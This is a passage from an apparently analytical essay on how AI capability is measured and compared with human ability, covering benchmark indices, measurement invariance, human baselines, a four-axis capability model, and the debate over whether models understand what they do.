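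Lewis acknowledges weaknesses in his case. Benchmarks may have become better at distinguishing between models, and the ECI's slopes may have correctly adjusted for this, as they are meant to. The older benchmarks may also have low slopes only because evaluators mostly tried them on recent models, which score near the maximum. He chose the start of 2024 as a dividing line somewhat arbitrarily and looked up some benchmark dates himself.

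It seems more likely than not that progress in programming and mathematics really accelerated, because the acceleration appears on several measures and how developers trained the models could plausibly explain it. How much it accelerated is much less certain. Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves also fit each measure well, so the data may not contain a sharp bend of the kind that would still appear on a different scale. It also warns that computers can easily check answers in these subjects, which makes the subjects easy to train on. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

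### Human working time as a unit

Defenders of the time horizon can accept much of this and still prefer it to an index. Lizka Vaintrob made an earlier version of Lewis's argument in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, where she compared benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror. She was less worried about the time horizon because it directly estimates a real-world quantity. A METR employee argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that expert time is the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive. A manager can understand what it means for a model to complete half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours, but not what an ECI of 150 means.

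Human time also makes different tasks comparable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls it a "common currency" and takes METR's clear trend as a sign that it measures something real. He also notes that it fails for some tasks, since people very quickly do some spatial reasoning tasks that are difficult for AI, and AI quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but that METR found only a weak relation for understanding video. Mertens and colleagues also found only a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant work.

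The unit also depends on whom METR times. On tasks taken from maintaining its own code, METR found that its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired for timing, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker. The choice of worker affects the length of the horizons much more than their trend, because if faster workers cut every time by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink together and the doubling time would stay the same.

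The linear reading would not be absurd if the horizon measured economic usefulness instead of intelligence. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long would be about twice as useful. Lewis thinks this helps the linear reading only a little. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from showing a 20% loss of productivity with AI to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He also believes AI agents have since changed how programmers work, though the horizon stayed on its trend throughout.

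Lewis prefers to measure usefulness directly in money, a unit customers already care about. What they will pay for a newer model shows how much they value the improvement, but not how much more capable the model is.

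## Whether humans and machines can be measured by the same tests

METR times people on its tasks and reports how models do on them, but the same task can measure different things in a person and a machine. Intelligence tests often include vocabulary because people pick up most words from context, so those who know many words also tend to reason well. A language model has processed most dictionary words along with their definitions, so it can get nearly full marks regardless of how well it reasons. The test therefore measures a broad ability in people but mainly recall in the model.

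### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same property in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain this with a simple equation for someone's score on question *i*:

*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = α<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*i*</sub>ξ + ε<sub>*i*</sub>

- ξ is the underlying property, such as reasoning ability.
- λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loading, or how much the score rises with that property.
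- α<sub>*i*</sub> is the intercept, the part of the score that doesn't depend on it.
- ε<sub>*i*</sub> is random noise.

Invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists also check weaker conditions. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong together in both groups, metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that direct comparisons between groups are uninterpretable without scalar invariance or its equivalent for graded answers.

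Suppose a person's score on a vocabulary test equals their reasoning ability, while a model's score is 85 plus a tenth of its reasoning ability. A score of 90 then means an ability of 90 in a person and 50 in a model. The test ranks ability correctly within each group, but it ranks a model with an ability of 50 above a person with an ability of 80.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) had language models answer psychologists' questions in place of particular people. In one classic experiment, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many African countries there are. Their estimates drift toward the number they saw, which shows how far an irrelevant figure can sway someone who is unsure. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in between 93% and 99.95% of cases, so for them the question tested knowledge of geography instead.

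Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop treating such scores as evidence of human traits and to develop tests for AI instead. They are right about traits, but some comparisons are only about performance on particular tasks. A company that needs chemistry questions answered can compare a model's score with a chemist's on a good sample of those questions, without knowing whether the two use the same ability. Measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in both groups, matters when someone uses the score to draw conclusions about intelligence or about tasks that weren't on the test.

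### Students and chatbots on the same exams

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) checked individual exam questions for this problem. The researchers used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, one older and one newer from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. For each question, the researchers compared people and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test. If the question works the same way for both groups, people and chatbots with matching scores should be equally likely to get it right.

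Ten of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 quantitative ones failed this check under the researchers' main method. To see how often the method raised false alarms, they ran it 50 times with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. It raised none on the entrance exam. In chemistry, it wrongly flagged three questions in more than a tenth of the runs, including one of the ten that had failed with the chatbots.

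The average chemistry scores, about 71% for students and about 76% for chatbots, concealed these differences. On a question about the concentration of a solution through several changes, 92% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 43% of the students'. On a question about gas volumes, where a phrase implied which rule to use, the chatbots got 37% and the students 78%. Two chemistry specialists who reviewed the questions concluded that the chatbots were good at applying formal rules and avoiding common misconceptions. They were worse at diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

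Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than twenty students, so the 120 chatbot attempts provide less information than attempts by 120 students would. The newer chatbots may also have seen the questions in training. The method can only find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test. If recall helped a chatbot equally on every question, no question would stand out, so the method would miss the problem with a vocabulary test.

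Most of the entrance exam questions did pass, and other evidence suggests that some of the same things are hard for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of question difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. A shared order can help someone choose exam questions, but it doesn't establish equal loadings or intercepts, which a common scale for people and models requires.

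The failures are clearer on personality tests. When Zhang and Ma compared people's answers with those of models imitating them, none of the comparisons reached metric invariance, and over half the questions had significantly different loadings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not match the models' behavior on practical tasks. These tests don't measure ability, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence, but they show that plausible scores can come from answers with a very different structure from people's.

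### Rules for a fair comparison

A test can also understate a system's ability. GPT-5 did much better on the search for hidden tokens once it had a text description, so its first score was a poor measure of how well it could keep track of a search.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, distinguishes what a system is able to do from what a particular test allows it to show. Taking image recognition as his main example, he proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer:

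- **Give machines human limits.** Some changes to an image mislead a machine but are too faint for the human eye to detect. A person who isn't misled may simply not have seen them.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** A program that classifies images has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a picture is just a pattern. When experimenters gave people a choice of labels for strange images that machines had misclassified, people picked the machine's label more often than chance.
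- **Adapt the task to each.** The same materials can make different demands on people and machines. If researchers want to know how small a fragment of a picture each can recognize, they should look for the machine's smallest fragments separately, not test it on the ones that suit people.

In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models. They describe two mistakes. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The model may have failed because the test required something irrelevant to that ability, because it had no room to work through intermediate steps, or because another process inside the model interfered. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it did the task differently from people.

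The second warning doesn't rule out the complaint about vocabulary. Recall is a problem because a model that relies on it may fail on unfamiliar questions that reasoning should be able to handle, not because recall differs from human reasoning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* gives the example of a model that passes a test about other people's beliefs by retrieving a similar case from its training data. Researchers can check for this by changing the details of the question, and a model can pass that check without thinking as people do.

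Neither set of rules determines how much help is fair. The text description removes an irrelevant obstacle if the search task is meant to test memory and planning, but it gives away the answer if the task is meant to test vision. Evaluators therefore have to choose an ability more specific than "general intelligence" to measure before they can say whether a comparison was fair.

### Four axes instead of one

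In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an attempt to put people and models on the same set of axes. It had previously added human scores to a one-axis version of the ECI, which left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. One axis couldn't fit the human scores. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI, the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, while many models do the reverse. If each test-taker has one ability score and each test has one difficulty, people can't be both above and below the same models.

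The new version gives every test-taker four abilities, θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub>. With *c* for the score from random guessing, *d* for the benchmark's difficulty and λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>4</sub> for how much each ability counts on it, the expected score is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) σ(λ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>θ<sub>3</sub> + λ<sub>4</sub>θ<sub>4</sub> − *d*)

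The lab fitted nine human tiers alongside the AI models, treating each tier as another test-taker. The tiers range from "Average Human" to "Committee of Domain Experts" and include two of high school students.

This equation is compensatory, meaning that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A non-compensatory model assumes that a test requires all its skills at once, so the model multiplies the separate curves for each skill. The difference matters most for systems with uneven skills. Suppose a test uses two skills equally, has a difficulty of 0 and allows no guessing. One test-taker has abilities of 2 and −2, and another has 0 and 0. The compensatory equation gives both 50%, while the non-compensatory model gives the uneven test-taker about 10% and the even one 25%.

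The lab tried the non-compensatory form, but the calculations didn't converge. A mixed form worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are a practical reason to use the compensatory form, but they aren't good evidence that an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses in actual work, because the data were so sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six scores.

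With so few scores, many arrangements of abilities fit equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions. A domain expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. Each new release in a family of models was also likely, though not certain, to improve on the last, by more if more time had passed. With both assumptions, the runs agreed on the axes:

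| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Predicted crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Above the average human, near skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human tier | Already past |
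| Agentic Capabilities | Software repair, paid remote work | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had run the main tests on recent models | None given |

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one axis did. The gain was about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. This is strong evidence against a single axis for people and models together, and it doesn't depend much on how the lab named the four axes.

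The evidence for the crossing dates is much weaker. The lab's table of human scores has no results for domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or the visual physics test. Their positions in Fluid Intelligence come from their scores on other tests and from the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. A chemistry professor may be no better at grid puzzles than an engineering graduate, so the date in 2027 could refer to a level that no expert has demonstrated. The table also has no human scores on any of the three benchmarks that best define Agentic Capabilities.

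Four of the ten runs also placed the human tiers much lower on Agentic Capabilities than the other six did, so models would soon pass all of them. The same four placed the tiers higher on Fluid Intelligence, so the best models were still below the average human. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well. Even in the other six, the 95% intervals for when models would pass some tiers extended as far as 2035. The lab completed the work days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so neither the positions nor the trends include that model.

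On the science axis, every model since 2023 ranked above the human tiers. The lab attributes this more to breadth of recall than to the ability to do science. Domain experts scored 43% on the hazardous chemistry test and the best model scored 81%, partly because no chemist knows every branch of the field. A model can succeed on such questions without the years of laboratory training that usually accompany success in people. Adding axes lets people and models have different profiles, but each benchmark still has the same loadings for both. The four-axis analysis therefore assumes a form of measurement invariance without testing it.

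### Which people set the baseline

The human scores in the lab's table vary so much that a model can be above or below human level on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Lower human score | Higher human score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35%, online workers | 90%, estimate for students at the 95th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond | 22%, people with or pursuing PhDs in other fields | 81%, PhDs in the field |
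| MATH Level 5 | 40%, a computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics | 90%, a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60%, average test-taker | almost 100%, human panel |

Each figure in the mathematics row comes from one person, but the panel score for ARC-AGI-2 combines the successes of many test-takers. The 35% figure for mathematicians on FrontierMath likewise counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved, with four and a half hours and internet access. The lab's 80% figure for expert committees on legal and financial tasks measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the tasks.

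Which of these groups is the right baseline depends on the question being asked. A hospital deciding whether a model can replace a specialist's second opinion needs specialists as the baseline. Someone asking whether a model could help an untrained person needs untrained people, and should test them with the reference materials they would normally use. Google DeepMind has proposed a protocol for collecting baselines, but a better sample only makes the chosen group's score more accurate and doesn't determine which group to choose.

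### Easy for people, hard for AI

Chollet's puzzles became the standard example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On ARC-AGI-2, a leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026 one scored 92.5%, far above the average human test-taker but still below the panel.

That is a very large change in 14 months, and it counts against treating any particular weakness as a lasting difference between AI and people. It is less clear what the models gained. They may have acquired the ability that people use to solve the puzzles, or developers may have trained them on enough similar puzzles to make the type familiar. In the second case, a model's score would no longer mean what it did before, though a person's score would.

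Test designers can also look for new weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor, leading models again started below 1%. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel could be right that people will keep some advantages, even if none on their list lasts long. But because designers search for tasks on which people beat AI, finding one is weak evidence about how many remain. The time it takes to find one would be better evidence.

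### Human level as a threshold

If the tests are imperfect and human baselines vary, "human level" might still work as a threshold. In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

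1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. This takes breadth across many subjects and real depth in them. It doesn't take perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking, since no individual person is perfect or universal.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from their behavior, and should judge machines by the same standard.
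4. By that standard, current language models qualify.

For the last step, Chen and his colleagues use evidence at three levels, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes in an article about the essay. The lowest level requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle level requires expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They say that leading models meet the first two levels, and that the third is irrelevant because few humans reach it.

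The threshold that Chen and his colleagues use doesn't require placing all minds on a single scale. A driving test decides who may drive, but it doesn't rank two people who pass when one parks badly and the other brakes too late. Chen and his colleagues accept that any exact boundary would be arbitrary, and they rely on clear cases. Humans meet the threshold, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

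The third step is harder to defend. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to anything typed on a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. We infer intelligence from a person's behavior partly because we know that a human brain produced it. He argues that taking a machine's different origin into account is not bias.

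No real model could be such a look-up table, because the table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replies that the example only has to show that a system can produce good output without being intelligent, and he thinks current models, though smaller, do the same. But the example doesn't show that he is right about current models. A model that reliably solves problems unlike anything in its training data can't be looking up stored answers, so its success on new problems is better evidence of intelligence than its exam results.

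Chen and his colleagues also point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for AI. But we already know how abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly read a simple diagram, so nobody needs to test that. The chatbots in Zeinfeld's study kept track of multi-step solutions better than most students did, but still had trouble with the diagrams. Asking for more evidence from a machine is therefore not a double standard, as long as the extra evidence is about abilities we could infer from a person's results.

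Several other replies concern the definition. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark performance with flexibility in the real world. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notices that the essay defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but calls it anthropocentric to require the tasks that involve a body. Chen and his colleagues could answer that controlling one's muscles isn't a cognitive task, but planning a movement and judging whether a shelf will hold seem to be cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

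The threshold is usable if whoever applies it specifies which tasks, which people and how many failures "almost all" allows. Different choices can still give different answers for the same system. In six of the ten runs of the four-axis analysis, the best models of August 2026 had passed the average human in Fluid Intelligence, but not in the other four.

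## Competence and understanding

Maudlin's look-up table would answer every question without understanding any of them, so test scores can't establish whether a system that succeeds at a task understands what the task is about.

Performance is what a system does on one occasion. Competence is reliable success at a kind of task over a stated range of conditions. Understanding is a grasp of how things are related, which helps a system explain them, apply what it knows to new problems and correct errors. A student who guesses the solution of a quadratic equation has performed well. If she can solve any such equation with the formula, she is competent. If she can also explain why the formula works and notice when an answer can't be right, she understands it.

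A single result can understate or overstate a model's competence. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited failures of leading models on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks. On corrected sets of problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% at least once in four attempts. This does not establish near-complete competence, because a model with an even chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score about 94% on the same measure. The paper acknowledges that the average over all four attempts is a better guide to reliability.

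### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that involve no understanding. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a calculator adds correctly without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of many simpler competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that some minds have and others lack.

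Language models turned this into a dispute within AI research. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the arguments over whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. People in this debate can mean different things by understanding:

- Having concepts like the ones people have. A mistake that no person would make then counts heavily against a model.
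- Predicting well. A strange mistake then matters only as far as it lowers accuracy.
- Having any of several kinds of grasp, of which the human kind is one. A critic or defender then has to specify the kind.

Mitchell and Krakauer lean toward the last of these. Their survey concludes that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding" but, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes, offers no definition of its own. That paper proposes a framework in which evaluators can vary the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations they require, so a system could meet one standard of understanding and fail another.

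### Potemkin understanding

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this precise. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere else. (Potemkin villages were façades with nothing behind them.)

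The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then had to recognize and produce examples of each concept, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or no longer fit it.

About 94% of the models' definitions were correct. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, the models got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, and 40% of the examples they produced or edited. (The published figure for recognition is 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't follow it. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

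These error rates are high, but it is less clear that they show an inhuman kind of misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they had no human comparison group. Students sometimes recite a definition and misapply it, so a definition may be a poor keystone for people too. When the researchers added several recognition questions to the keystone, models that passed the longer version did only modestly better on further questions. Also, only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to tell whether defining a concept correctly made a model any better at using it.

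Each model also judged examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, getting about 33% of the grades wrong compared with 23%. No one appears to have repeated these experiments on models from 2026, so the error rates may well be out of date.

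### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

If understanding means predicting well, a system that predicts the planets' positions understands their motion. The history of astronomy suggests otherwise. Kepler's ellipses described where planets would be, while Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would get from the first to the second:

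1. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position.
2. They checked it on new solar systems, where its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.
3. They trained it further on examples of the true gravitational forces, and had it predict others.
4. They ran a program that searches for a formula to describe the predicted forces.

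The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where the *m*'s are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

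The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still be unable to work out the forces from a limited set of examples. The odd formulas don't mean that the network had learned five false laws, because the program has to return some formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

The way the network received its data may be partly to blame. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and that the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave small networks continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They then looked for two kinds of quantity in the networks' internal activity. In this table, 1 means that a simple formula can read the quantity from that activity perfectly:

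| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

The networks with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so Kepler's method was better for their task. Newton's method has an advantage only on tasks that go beyond that one. Unlike Vafa's team, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the networks that encoded the force could apply it to new tasks, and a network does not necessarily use a quantity that researchers can read from it.

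Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models were given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most results were poor, even though these models can state Newton's law. However, the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces. Recognizing where a known law applies is part of understanding it, but a physicist might also struggle with unlabeled numbers.

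*TempoBench* (2025) also found that leading models were better at following a process than at explaining its outcome. They worked through the steps of a system with 75 to 96% accuracy. When they had to identify what an outcome had required, at most about 66% of the items they listed were necessary.

### Invented physics

A model that has processed many physics textbooks may answer questions from memory. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tries to prevent this by testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on worlds with different physical laws. In the easiest world, force is proportional to speed (*F* = *mv*) instead of acceleration (*F* = *ma*), so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go.

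Each model got 12 everyday observations of this kind, without the law. It had to find rules that explained them, rewrite the rules in a usable form, predict what would happen in new situations, and review its own work. Each step took place in a new session, so the model had only the text of its earlier answers to work from.

Six of the 15 trials passed. Three of GPT-5.5's trials failed only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized, so nine would have passed on content alone. Gemini fell back on ordinary physics in four of its five attempts to find the rules, but its later predictions were right in three of those four. This is the reverse of a potemkin, since the model applied rules it had not stated correctly.

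Six of 15 trials also passed in a world that followed Aristotle's mechanics. No trial passed in the hardest world, where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, including in mechanics, heat, rotation and orbits. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to standard physics. Their reviews were poor in all three worlds. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported no error.

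Zhang ran only five trials per model in each world, and Claude and GPT models did most of the judging. Zhang also didn't test people, some of whom would find it hard to set ordinary physics aside.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network produces its outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the field's findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns in text. They draw on grokking, among other phenomena, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, begins to solve new ones. This suggests that the network has switched from storing many answers to using a general method.

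Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models contain forms of internal organization that could support something like understanding. They add that models differ from human thinkers in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. This could explain how a model can define a concept and then misapply it, if defining and applying depend on different mechanisms.

Networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, but their grasp of the game can be partial. Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board, so the networks seem to have kept roughly what they needed to choose a move.

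However, learning from moves helped with other questions about the board. A network that had first learned from moves then learned to tell with 96% accuracy which player had more tiles, compared with 75% for a network of the same design without that earlier training. The first network had learned a good deal about the board, though probably not a complete picture of it.

### A counterexample to Erdős

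A model that solves an open problem in mathematics is unlikely to have memorized the solution. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to Zhang, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its internal reasoning models had constructed a counterexample, which the company verified with nine outside mathematicians.

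If the construction is correct, the conjecture is false, however the model found it. This is strong evidence that the model could do something very difficult, but measuring its success rate would require counting its failed attempts too. People had also chosen the problem and decided what would count as a solution.

The verification checked the mathematics but not how well the model understood the result. Mathematicians could test that understanding by asking the model which related conjectures the same idea refutes, or by inserting a mistake into the proof and seeing whether the model can find and repair it.

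### Mistakes no human would make

Critics often infer a lack of understanding from strange errors:

1. Anyone who understands a thing avoids certain mistakes about it.
2. A system makes one of those mistakes.
3. The system therefore doesn't understand the thing, however often it is right elsewhere.

*Understanding Understanding* describes how Marcus and Ernest Davis have collected language models' mistakes as signs that the models lack understanding. An older version of the argument concerns adversarial images, which mislead a program through changes too faint for people to see. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such programs had built a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data, without learning the true concepts.

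Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the errors may come from an alien method instead of a lack of one. They cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that image classifiers respond consistently to features that people can't see. People also make mistakes that might look ridiculous to a being that didn't share them, such as falling for optical illusions, but nobody treats these as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

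This is a good answer to anyone who infers low overall intelligence from one bizarre error. It is a weaker answer to the narrower conclusion that the system doesn't understand the thing it got wrong. A classifier may identify poodles by a pattern that accompanies them in ordinary photographs but has little to do with being a poodle. It will then fail when either appears without the other, even if it applies its method consistently.

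The comparison with illusions also leaves out people's ability to correct for an illusion they know about. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has measured them, but she can explain the illusion and allow for it when she cuts a plank. GPT-4o's answer that its own lines didn't rhyme is a little like measuring, but it came too late to improve the poem. Zhang's models usually missed their errors even when their task was to look for them.

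A mistake that no human would make shows that a system works differently from us. It becomes good evidence against understanding if the system also can't detect the mistake, explain it or avoid it in similar cases. The same standard applies to people. They find abstract logic hard, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but they can often see where they went wrong.

### A separate dimension or a wider range of competence

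Understanding might just be competence over a wider range of conditions. On this view, the orbit network lacks understanding because it can only predict positions, and working out forces or explaining an orbit would be further competences. The view fits nearly all the behavioral evidence, since each test of understanding was itself a test of success at some task. It also fits Dennett's idea that comprehension grows out of simpler abilities.

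The range of a system's competences doesn't show how they are connected. Suppose two systems can each explain 80% of the concepts in a subject, apply 80% of them and find mistakes about 80% of them. If the first system fails on the same concepts in all three tasks, it succeeds at all three for 80% of the concepts. If the second system's failures are unrelated from task to task, it does so for only about 51%. Their average scores are the same, but the first system's successes look as if they have a common source.

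*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models with questions about how objects move and collide. Models that passed the relevant subtests of perception and physics were hardly more likely to answer the main question correctly, and sometimes less likely. This suggests that models answer the main questions using shortcuts or separate skills, although the same pattern would appear if they were mostly guessing.

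A stronger test would teach a system one changed fact and measure how far the change spreads to its other answers. Researchers could take two systems with equal scores on all the tasks and teach both that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They could then ask about orbits, tides and the weight of a climber on a mountain. If one system revised all its answers and the other needed separate training on each topic, they would differ in a way that their range of competence did not show. Understanding would then need its own dimension, which would be unnecessary if systems with equal range always revised their answers equally well.

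Zhang's invented worlds come closest to this test. In the *F* = *mv* world, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with the amount ordinary physics would give. That error was frequent in the world where everything decays. The models could apply a changed law within one area of physics, but not a changed rule across four areas at once. This looks like a limit on how widely they can apply a change, so it doesn't yet justify treating understanding as an extra quantity. There is still good reason to test explanation, transfer and correction separately from prediction, because the orbit network predicted almost perfectly and couldn't find the force.

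## Agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and starting actions. A network that predicts orbits does nothing with its predictions, but a spacecraft's autopilot has some agency because it could use them to decide when to fire an engine, check whether the burn worked and fire again if it didn't.

AI researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's definition, which covers systems where a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. A system that keeps failing at its tasks could be an agent by Anthropic's definition but not by OpenAI's. A leading 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent more broadly, as anything that we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes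 a thermostat. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a tension between technical uses of the term like these, which often leave out subjectivity and moral responsibility, and philosophical uses.

One way to avoid the dispute is to describe how much agency a system has, and of what kinds. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) uses five properties: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Lassiter and Bent also list five properties, including autonomy and goals, but they include learning and leave out acting for reasons.

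### Four dimensions of agency

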